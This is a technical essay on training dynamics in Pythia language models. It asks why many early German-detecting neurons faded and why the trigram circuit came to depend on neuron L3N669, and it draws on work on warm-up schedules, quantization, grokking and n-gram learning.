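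Features found in the final model may also fail to describe earlier checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested this on the table that Pythia 160M uses to turn the residual stream into scores. Features learned from the final version of the table described that version well but failed on early checkpoints. Features learned separately for each checkpoint worked, but many more had to be active at once. Quirke and colleagues avoided this problem when identifying neurons, because they searched for German neurons throughout training. But if they chose the trigrams using only the final model, they would have missed any that depended on L3N669 for a while and later stopped.

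## Early German-detecting neurons that disappeared, and the warm-up question

Early in training, L3N669 was one of many neurons whose activations distinguished German from English. Quirke and colleagues probed the model's neurons throughout training and found that 229 of the 12,288 (1.9%) reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some checkpoint.

Most of the 229 neurons scored highest around checkpoint 10, and their scores fell steeply between checkpoints 10 and 15. If the checkpoint numbers count from 0, this period runs from step 512 to step 5,000. Most of the neurons therefore no longer separated the two languages well by the time 4% of training was complete.

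### Removing the neurons one at a time

To find out whether the model used these neurons, Quirke and colleagues ablated each one separately at different points in training, as they did with L3N669. For most neurons, this did not noticeably change the loss on German or English. A few, including L3N669, kept their high scores and gradually became important. The researchers had expected larger effects and do not know why the model formed so many German neurons that it barely used.

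This result is less certain because the chart of ablation effects has a value only at every tenth checkpoint. If the series starts at 0, it includes checkpoint 10, when most of the neurons were near their peak, but the next value is at checkpoint 20, when most had already faded. The evidence that the neurons were unimportant while they lasted therefore comes from roughly one checkpoint.

Removing neurons one at a time can also hide their combined effect. Suppose 200 neurons carry the same German signal and together lower the loss on German text by 10%, each contributing equally. Removing one would raise the loss by about 0.05%, too little to see on a chart, and the remaining 199 might fully compensate for it. Ablating all 229 neurons together at checkpoint 10 would show whether the early model relied on them as a group, but the published results cover only individual neurons.

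### What a neuron's best score can show

An F1 of 0.85 still allows many errors. If precision and recall are equal, a neuron at this level misses 300 of the 2,000 German test values and wrongly flags 300 English ones. L3N669 later made about a fifth as many errors. A slightly higher or lower cut-off would also have changed the total of 229.

Choosing neurons by their best score over training could inflate their scores, because each checkpoint is another chance to get lucky, but the test was large enough to limit this. With 4,000 independent test values, chance typically moves a score of 0.85 by only about 0.006. For a neuron whose true score never changed, the best of 154 results would be around 0.015 too high, which could lift a neuron from 0.84 to above the cutoff but not one from 0.7.

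Selecting neurons by their peak scores guarantees that they will score lower at other checkpoints, but it does not explain why so many declined together. If the neurons had peaked at different times, some would have risen while others fell, and their median score would have stayed fairly level. The steep drop in the median after checkpoint 10 therefore reflects a real change in the model.

The total combines all checkpoints, so it doesn't show how many German neurons existed at once. It also lacks a comparison. Counting the neurons that separated French from English, or code from prose, would show whether German was unusual. If hundreds of neurons passed each test, that would suggest the early model was sensitive to differences between kinds of text in general.

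The model can still recognise German after a neuron's F1 falls, because the probe only tests whether a single threshold on a single neuron separates German from other text. A neuron that starts responding to other things as well would score lower even if it remained active on German, and several such neurons together could still identify the language. Quirke and colleagues describe the early neurons as both "unlearned" and "quickly repurposed". The second term is more specific, but they do not report what the neurons did afterwards.

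### Class-selective neurons in image networks

Image networks also form specialised neurons early and then lose many of them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how strongly each neuron favoured one class of image, such as a breed of dog. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their index is

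selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and r is its average on the others. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron with the same average on every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

Average selectivity rose sharply during the first of 90 epochs (passes through the training images). Over the next few epochs, it fell quickly in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part, which has to provide the information for the final choice of class.

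Ranadive and colleagues then set neurons to zero, starting with the most selective, and measured the network's accuracy as they removed more. In the early and middle parts of the network, this reduced accuracy more in the first epochs than later, although the pattern was less clear in one of the three parts they tested. Removing neurons in random order reduced accuracy by about the same amount throughout training. Even early on, it reduced accuracy more than removing the most selective neurons first, so selective neurons were never the most important in those parts of the network.

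Ranadive and colleagues also tested whether the network needed the early rise in selectivity, by adding a penalty to the training objective for selectivity in the network's early and middle parts. A strong penalty from the beginning kept accuracy lower throughout training, but when the same penalty began at epoch 5, the network did almost as well as one without it. Even starting it at epoch 1 caused little harm, which suggests that the critical period lies within the first epoch. A penalty a twentieth as strong made little difference whenever it began.

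These results give stronger evidence than ablation alone that something about early selectivity helps the network learn. But a strong penalty on an untrained network could disrupt learning in other ways, so the lower accuracy may not come entirely from the missing selective neurons.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the neurons provide a crude shortcut. They found that early and late layers represent images in unusually similar ways during the first epochs. An early layer could therefore pick up rough evidence of the class, and later layers could use it almost unchanged. Once the network learns better methods, it no longer needs the shortcut, but traces of it remain.

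Quirke and colleagues note the resemblance to their German neurons, which also appeared early and mostly faded. They add that the German neurons do not select an output class. An image network has to output the class, whereas Pythia uses the language only to help predict the next token.

The apparent difference in importance is harder to interpret. Selective neurons mattered more early in the image network's training, while most of the German neurons seemed not to matter at any time. But the image study removed neurons cumulatively and the German study removed them one at a time, which alone could explain the different results. The image study also averaged selectivity over whole parts of the network, so the rise and fall in selectivity that it found do not depend on choosing neurons by their best scores.

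Ranadive and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to networks trained on language. A comparable experiment on Pythia 70M would penalise neurons for separating German from English during the first few thousand steps, then test whether the model ended up worse at German. Without such an experiment, the comparison shows that temporary specialised neurons occur in other networks too, but not that the German ones served a similar purpose.

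### Why the warm-up is a suspect

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate warm-up partly explains why the German neurons appeared at about the same time as the rapid fall in loss. They leave open whether they observed a natural transition in learning or a peculiarity of the training procedure.

Simple arithmetic shows how a warm-up could produce a jump. As a rough measure of how far the weights can have moved, one can add up the learning rates of all the steps so far. While the rate rises linearly, the total after t steps is

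t² / (2W)

where W is the length of the warm-up and the result is in steps at the full rate. Pythia's warm-up lasted 1,430 steps, so the total is equivalent to about 23 full-rate steps at step 256 and about 92 at step 512. The interval between these two consecutive checkpoints therefore accounts for three times as much potential movement as all the training before it. Even steady learning could look sudden under these conditions.

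The fading of the German neurons might also be related to the learning rate schedule. Between steps 512 and 5,000, the learning rate rose from 36% of its peak to its peak, then stayed close to it. Larger updates could have disrupted neurons that formed while the updates were small. The timing fits, but many other things in the model changed during the same period.

Comparing the released Pythia models cannot isolate the effect of the learning-rate warm-up, because EleutherAI used the same type of learning-rate schedule for all sizes, as *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) describes. Isolating it requires new training runs with a different schedule.

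### Pythia retrained with a warm-up ten times as long

Belrose, Pope, Quirke and colleagues carried out such runs for *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They retrained Pythia 14M and Pythia 70M with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, ten times the original length, and compared how the models learned simple statistics of text.

The study used artificial text to measure this:

1. They counted how often each token occurs in the Pile (unigram statistics) and how often each token follows each other token (bigram statistics).
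2. They generated random sequences from these counts. In unigram text, each token appears with its usual frequency, regardless of its neighbours. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it.
3. They measured each checkpoint's loss on 4,096 sequences of each kind.

A model's loss on unigram text falls while it is learning token frequencies, because predicting purely by frequency is optimal for such text. The loss rises when the model starts to rely on patterns such as grammar and common phrases, which unigram text lacks.

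With the original warm-up, the loss on unigram and bigram text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigram text, and then rose until about step 1,000. The loss later fell again, probably because the models learned to recognise the kind of text from the earlier part of a sequence. In the smaller models, it seemed to rise once more towards the end of training.

Lengthening the warm-up did not consistently change the overall shape of these curves, and different random starts had very little effect. The study also tested image classifiers, including one trained without warm-up, and found that they also tended to learn simple statistics before complex ones. The warm-up therefore does not seem to cause this order.

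This result does not settle the timing. If the sum of the learning rates determined when events occurred, a warm-up ten times as long would delay events within it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. On a logarithmic axis, the curve would shift right but keep its shape. The table applies this rule to the events in Pythia 70M.

| Event | Step with the original warm-up | Predicted step with the longer warm-up |
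|---|---|---|
| Lowest early loss on unigram and bigram text | 64 to 256 | about 200 to 810 |
| Most German neurons near their best | 512 | about 1,600 |
| Most German neurons have faded | 5,000 | about 11,000 |

The predictions are rough, because successive updates can cancel out and the pace of learning depends on more than the learning rate. They would still be easy to check by running the German probe on the retrained Pythia 70M. If the neurons appeared and faded at the original steps, the schedule would have little effect on either change. If both changes came later by about the predicted amounts, the warm-up would affect their timing but not necessarily cause them. If the neurons appeared one after another, the original warm-up probably made them appear together.

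Belrose and colleagues' result makes it less likely that the schedule created the general order of learning in Pythia 70M. It does not rule out the narrower suspicion that the warm-up compressed several changes into a short period. They did not measure individual neurons, German text or the 189 trigrams, so their result provides no evidence about why the German neurons faded.

### The order of learning in other models

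The same order appears in models that differ from Pythia in much more than their warm-up. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen examined 1,418 copies of models saved at different points in training. These included Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText, a different text collection from Pythia's. The researchers also trained 18 new models on OpenWebText. Six were transformers of the Pythia design, and the others used Mamba and RWKV, two designs without a transformer's attention heads.

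For about 78,000 words in English sentences, they compared the probability each model gave to the word with its n-gram probability, for n from 1 to 5. A word's 1-gram probability is its frequency, while its 5-gram probability also depends on the four preceding words. In all the models, the match with frequency peaked first, followed by the match with two-word sequences, then three-word sequences and so on.

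The researchers also predicted the models' log-probabilities for each word from its frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Early in training, the influence of frequency rose sharply while the influence of 5-grams stayed at or slightly below zero. Frequency then became less important and 5-grams more so, until both levelled off. When the influence of frequency peaked, the models behaved much like a table of word frequencies, and the three quantities together accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in each model's log-probabilities.

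Larger Pythia models generally reached these phases at earlier steps than smaller ones. If the warm-up was equally long at every size, this suggests that something besides the warm-up also affected their timing. Smaller models also continued to rely more on word frequency, which could help explain why a neuron that boosts frequent German tokens is so useful to Pythia 70M.

Michaelov and colleagues studied English words and the models' outputs, and their Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Their results support the view that language models in general learn frequencies before longer sequences. However, we can't tell from the outputs whether other models also form and lose hundreds of language-sensitive neurons during training.

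### A possible by-product of early learning

One hypothesis is that a model that has learned little beyond token frequencies would have many language-sensitive neurons anyway. After learning which tokens are common overall, a model can improve its predictions by learning which are common in each kind of text. The most common tokens in German and English are very different, so the difference between the languages could be one of the largest patterns in the residual stream at this stage. Many neurons might then respond to it because the stream contains few other patterns.

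An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose German text moves the residual stream 3 units one way along one direction, and English text moves it 3 units the other way. Unrelated properties of the text also move the stream by about 1 unit in each of 10 other directions. If we ignore the GELU, a neuron with random input weights has about a 30% chance of separating the languages with an F1 of 0.85. With 100 other directions instead of 10, the chance falls below 0.1%, because the unrelated movements usually hide the difference between the languages.

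On this account, the German neurons faded because the model learned more features. This would also explain why removing one of them had so little effect, since the neuron would only duplicate information already in the residual stream.

The timing only partly fits this hypothesis. The loss on unigram text was lowest between steps 64 and 256, but most German neurons peaked around step 512, when the model was already learning trigrams. For the hypothesis to hold, the model would have to learn token frequencies within each language slightly later than overall frequencies, while it still has few other features.

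Alternatively, training may have pushed many neurons towards detecting German because each could reduce the loss in the same way. This would resemble the shortcut that Ranadive and colleagues propose for image networks, in which all layers learn the same rough distinction together.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by taking the model at checkpoint 10, replacing each neuron's input weights with random ones of the same overall size, and running the German probe again. If about as many neurons passed with random weights, there would be no need for a special explanation of the original ones. If far fewer passed, training must have made the original neurons sensitive to German, even though most of them soon took on other roles.

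## Why a circuit might form without lowering the loss

Pythia 70M predicted the 189 German trigrams about as well before its predictions depended on L3N669 as afterwards. Quirke and colleagues call it a mystery that the circuit forms at all.

Training works by lowering the loss, so a change that continues for tens of thousands of steps would normally bring some gain. But training lowers the average loss over a whole batch of text, and the 189 trigrams are a tiny part of that text, so the change could have lowered the loss elsewhere without changing it on the trigrams. It could also have made the weights smaller, if training penalises large ones, or been a side effect of something else the model was learning.

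A model's average loss can fall even while the model gets worse at a particular task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a task on which the released Pythia models get worse early in training and then recover. While Pythia 160M was getting worse at this task, its loss on a fixed sample of the Pile kept falling.

### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

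Some quanta are useful more often than others, and the theory assumes that networks learn the most useful ones first. If the k-th quantum helps on a share pₖ of tokens, then

pₖ ∝ 1 / k^(1 + α)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens that need it. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

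The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum the model hasn't yet learned. This share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^α, a smooth curve even though the model learns each quantum all at once. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from the losses of Pythia models of different sizes. At that value, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 5.6% of the loss above a.

They first tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks, some much more frequent than others. In each task, a network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The loss on each task stayed level for a while and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly.

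Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that, on real text, the loss on most tokens improves at several sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that these tokens need several quanta, but acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth. They write that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that their theory can accurately predict how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

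The German circuit fits the theory poorly because the dependence on L3N669 grew gradually and the trigrams' loss did not drop as this dependence grew. In the theory, a quantum should lower the loss on the tokens that use it, but b − a for the connection between L3N669 and the trigrams is close to zero on the trigrams.

Quirke and colleagues suggest that changes that only rearrange a model's internal mechanisms may differ in kind from changes that directly lower the loss, and may not happen in jumps. If so, the quantization model could still be right about how a network acquires skills while missing some of what happens inside it, and they do not claim to have refuted it. The connection could even be a quantum, or many small ones, if it lowers the loss on other text.

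### Many sudden connections could look gradual

A defender of the quantization model could reply that the gradual rise is an average of sudden changes in individual trigrams. Training continued for 123 intervals after checkpoint 30, when the dependence began to grow. If all 189 trigrams became connected to the German neuron in that time, one or two would do so in a typical interval, and the average would rise smoothly.

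Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how strong this smoothing can be. They trained a network on 64 odd-or-even tasks that occurred at different rates. The loss on each task dropped sharply, but the drop in the weighted average was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop on a single task.

They also made 32 tasks, each combining a part unique to that task with a part shared by all of them. On one of these tasks, the loss fell when the network learned the unique part, leveled off, and fell again when it learned the shared part. The German circuit has a similar structure, with a separate completion for each trigram and one language signal shared by all of them, but the trigrams' loss has no comparable second drop.

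The theory also suggests why the connection might come late. Minniti and colleagues derive that the time needed to learn a quantum is roughly proportional to

conditional complexity / demand

Demand is the share of examples that need the quantum. Conditional complexity is how hard the quantum is to learn, given what the network has already learned. Two circuits are easier to connect once both exist, but learning the connection will still take a long time if it helps on few tokens. A connection useful on one token in 100,000 would take 100 times as long to learn as an equally complex skill useful on one in 1,000.

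Even if separate curves for each trigram showed sudden changes, those changes might not correspond to single quanta. Minniti and colleagues warn that a sudden change on one task does not show whether the network learned one computation or several partial ones. The defenders' reply also explains only the gradual rise. Each sudden connection would still need to lower the loss somewhere or have some other cause.

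### Keeping German completions out of other text

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the circuit reduces interference by keeping German n-grams from partly activating on other text.

The toy neuron that completes "Parlament" can show how this would work. Its two matching tokens together add 2 to its input. The ungated version has no German input and a threshold of 1.5, while the gated version has German input and a threshold of 2.5.

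Suppose an English text contains neither token, but its other features add 1.7 to the neuron's input. The ungated neuron misfires with an activation of 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2, while the gated neuron stays inactive because 1.7 is below its threshold of 2.5.

A misfire raises the loss more when the model already gave the wrong ending a higher probability. For example, if each unit of activation adds 10 to the logit of "ent", a misfire of 0.2 adds 2. If the model had given "ent" a probability of 1%, the misfire would raise it to about 7% and increase the loss on the right token by 0.06. If the probability had been one in 10,000, the loss would rise by only 0.0006. Each misfire adds little to the loss, but a model with many n-gram circuits could have many misfires.

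Raising the ungated neuron's threshold to 1.9 instead would stop this misfire, but it would also reduce the activation on the real trigram to 0.1. To give "ent" the same boost as before, the neuron would need output weights five times as large. Any stray input above the new threshold would then wrongly boost "ent" by five times as much per unit of activation.

With the German signal, the threshold can rise without weakening the completion. The table shows the neuron's activation when the threshold and the signal's contribution increase together.

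| Input from German signal | Threshold | Trigram in German | Stray 1.7 in English | Stray 1.9 in English | Stray 1.7 in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The trigram measurement covers only the third column, which never changes. The benefit is in the English columns and would appear as a slightly lower loss on text outside the trigram set. Stray activation in German text stays the same because the German signal raises the neuron's input there by as much as the threshold has risen. On this account, even a much larger set of German passages might show no benefit. A test for it would need text in other languages, which makes up most of the Pile.

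This explanation could also account for the gradual rise, because gating helps a little at every step. Each increase in the threshold silences some more stray inputs, though the benefit shrinks as fewer strong ones remain. In an odd-or-even task, by contrast, partial progress brings no benefit, because knowing two of the three bits does not help predict the answer. The toy numbers do not show, however, that interference in Pythia 70M is large enough to drive the rise.

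### Weight decay and cheaper circuits

A change can also continue without lowering the prediction loss if it makes the model's weights smaller. Weight decay, a standard part of language-model training, penalises large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total that training minimises as

total = prediction loss + (c / 2) × (sum of squared weights)

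where c sets the strength of the penalty. If two circuits make equally good predictions, the one with smaller weights has the lower total.

They used this to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Their main task was addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A network can memorise the answers or learn a general method. On their account, grokking occurs when the general method is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. The network memorises first, then gradually strengthens the general method and weakens the memorised answers.

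Varma and colleagues tested several consequences of this idea. Memorising more examples required larger weights to produce the same logits, while the size of the weights the general method needed did not depend on the number of examples. Memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general method when the training set is small enough. In what they call ungrokking, networks that had learned the general method went back to memorising and failed on new examples when training continued on a small enough subset.

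The German trigrams resemble the first half of this story because the model changed how it made predictions that were already good. Whether weight decay favours the German circuit depends on how the circuit uses the extra signal. If each toy input has a weight of 1 and we count only input weights, the ungated neuron has a sum of squares of 1² + 1² = 2. The gated neuron with a threshold of 2.5 has a third weight, so its sum is 3, and weight decay would work against this version.

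But the neuron could also keep its threshold of 1.5 and use three inputs. If the two tokens and the German signal each had a weight of 2/3, the total input on a German trigram would still be 2 and the activation 0.5. The sum of the squared weights would fall to 3 × (2/3)² = 1.33. Removing the German signal would reduce the input to 1.33 and make the neuron inactive. Weight decay could therefore create the dependence that Quirke and colleagues observed, even without interference.

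The German signal can do only part of the work of activating the neuron. If it did too much, the neuron would activate on ordinary German text that contained only one of the tokens, and the prediction loss would rise.

The gradual change is consistent with this explanation. According to Varma and colleagues, grokking is sharp because no useful circuits exist between memorising and the general method, whereas language models contain many kinds of circuit that differ in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned. In the toy neuron, every intermediate set of weights also works.

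The comparison with grokking is otherwise loose. Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, so Varma and colleagues regard their explanation as incomplete. They add that efficiency is harder to define in a language model because its circuits do not predict even the training text perfectly. They also describe interference between circuits as a separate constraint on training, so both pressures could operate at once.

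### Two routes to the same prediction

The model could predict the same ending by two routes, one that depends on L3N669 and one that does not. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible and that the correct one leads by 5 logits. The loss is about 0.007 no matter how much of that lead each route supplies. Ablating L3N669 has no effect if the independent route supplies all of the lead, but raises the loss to 0.69 if the German-dependent route does.

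With two such routes, the model could shift from one to the other without changing the loss on the trigrams. This redundancy doesn't explain why the shift would go towards the German neuron. Some other pressure could favour that direction, or the balance could drift as the weights changed for unrelated reasons.

The selection problem that affects the trigrams also affects the neuron, which makes drift harder to dismiss. If the model's reliance on each of the 229 candidates had drifted at random, its reliance on the one that ended up most important would probably still show a long rise.

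### A signal that grew for other reasons

The dependence could also be a side effect of changes in L3N669 itself. The neuron has other uses, such as directly boosting frequent German tokens. If a stronger German signal were useful for those, the neuron's output would grow, and so would its effect on every later neuron whose input weights happened to align with that output.

Suppose this growth added 0.5 to the toy neuron's input on German text. With its old threshold of 1.5, the neuron would be too active on the trigram and would misfire more often on other German text. Training could correct this by raising the threshold to 2.0. The completion would then work as before, but ablating L3N669 would stop the toy neuron from firing.

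The trigram predictions would have come to depend on the German neuron without improving as a result. Only other uses of the neuron's signal would have lowered the loss.

### Theory on stage-wise learning of n-grams

Mathematical work on n-grams may also offer an answer. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied why training often stalls at simple solutions before improving. They used artificial sequences, each produced by its own randomly chosen rule. In a trigram sequence, the rule sets the probability of the next token based on the two before it. Because the rule changes with each sequence, the model can't memorise it and has to count earlier examples within the sequence.

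"Learning In-Context n-grams with Transformers: Sub-n-grams Are Near-Stationary Points" proves that solutions using too few of the preceding tokens are close to stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero and training makes little progress. The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. It relies on a more general result that the gradient is zero if the model predicts correctly from the last few tokens and small changes to its weights affect the predictions only through those same tokens.

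In an experiment with a five-token vocabulary and sequences 32 tokens long, two attention heads in the first layer initially attended equally to all earlier positions. Both then shifted to the previous token, and the loss levelled off. Later, one head shifted to the token two positions back, and the loss dropped again.

This theory does not predict that existing parts will connect late. In the theory, each stage adds a token of history and lowers the loss, but the loss on the German trigrams stayed level while Pythia came to depend on L3N669 to predict them. The model that Varre and colleagues analysed also has no feed-forward neurons. In addition, the German trigrams are sequences that Pythia memorised during training.

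The general condition could still help explain a delay, but the theory gives no particular reason for the connection to form as late as checkpoint 30. If a trigram circuit predicts well from two tokens, and small changes to its weights cannot bring in any earlier text, there is no gradient towards using the language. L3N669 already supplied information about earlier text by checkpoint 13, and the condition no longer held once later neurons could use that signal.

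### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Several of these causes could have acted together, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible explanation | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Many sudden connections | The effect of ablation on each trigram, using closely spaced checkpoints | Short jumps at different times |
| Less interference | The probability of German endings in English text at each checkpoint | Wrong endings become less likely as the dependence grows |
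| Weight decay | The growth of the dependence in new runs with different penalties | A weaker penalty makes it slower |
| Drift between two routes | The dependence in runs with different random starts | It grows in some runs and shrinks in others |
| A stronger signal for other uses | The alignment of L3N669's output weights with later neurons' input weights | The signal grows, but its alignment with the trigram neurons is no better than with others |

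Quirke and colleagues report none of these measurements for the German circuit. Some would need only the public checkpoints, but changing the weight decay would require new training runs.

The probability of German endings in English text could fall simply because the model gets better at English, so an intervention would give stronger evidence. Researchers could set L3N669 to its average activation on German text while the model reads English, and let only layers 4 and 5 respond to the change. If gating suppresses interference, wrong German endings should become more likely again, with a larger effect at checkpoint 100 than at checkpoint 20. If the loss on English barely changed, interference would be an unlikely reason for the circuit.

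Researchers could test interference against weight decay by continuing training from a checkpoint around 60 on German text alone. This would be similar to how Varma and colleagues changed the training data to produce ungrokking. Gating has no benefit when there are no other languages to interfere with, so under the interference explanation the dependence should stop growing. Weight decay would still favour spreading the computation over three inputs. The run would have to be short, because training only on German would soon change the model in many other ways.

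The closest existing measurements concern subject-verb agreement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* followed ten runs of Pythia 410M with different random starts. After the models had learned the task, the number of neurons needed to account for at least half of the effect on agreement generally fell. No run had the same three leading attention heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. These later changes brought no improvement on the test, where median accuracy was 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end.

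The common trend towards fewer neurons suggests a systematic pressure, since pure drift should have made some circuits smaller and others larger. In two runs, however, the number of neurons rose sharply when the training loss spiked. The study compares the general pattern with grokking and suggests that a loose early circuit might serve as a scaffold for a more specialised one, but it does not test a cause.

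In Pythia 1B, the study also checked whether the same neurons remained involved. Of the 21 subject neurons it identified at step 18,000, 18 were still in the set at the end of training. A similar check on layers 4 and 5 of Pythia 70M would show whether the original trigram neurons began to use the German signal or other neurons replaced them.
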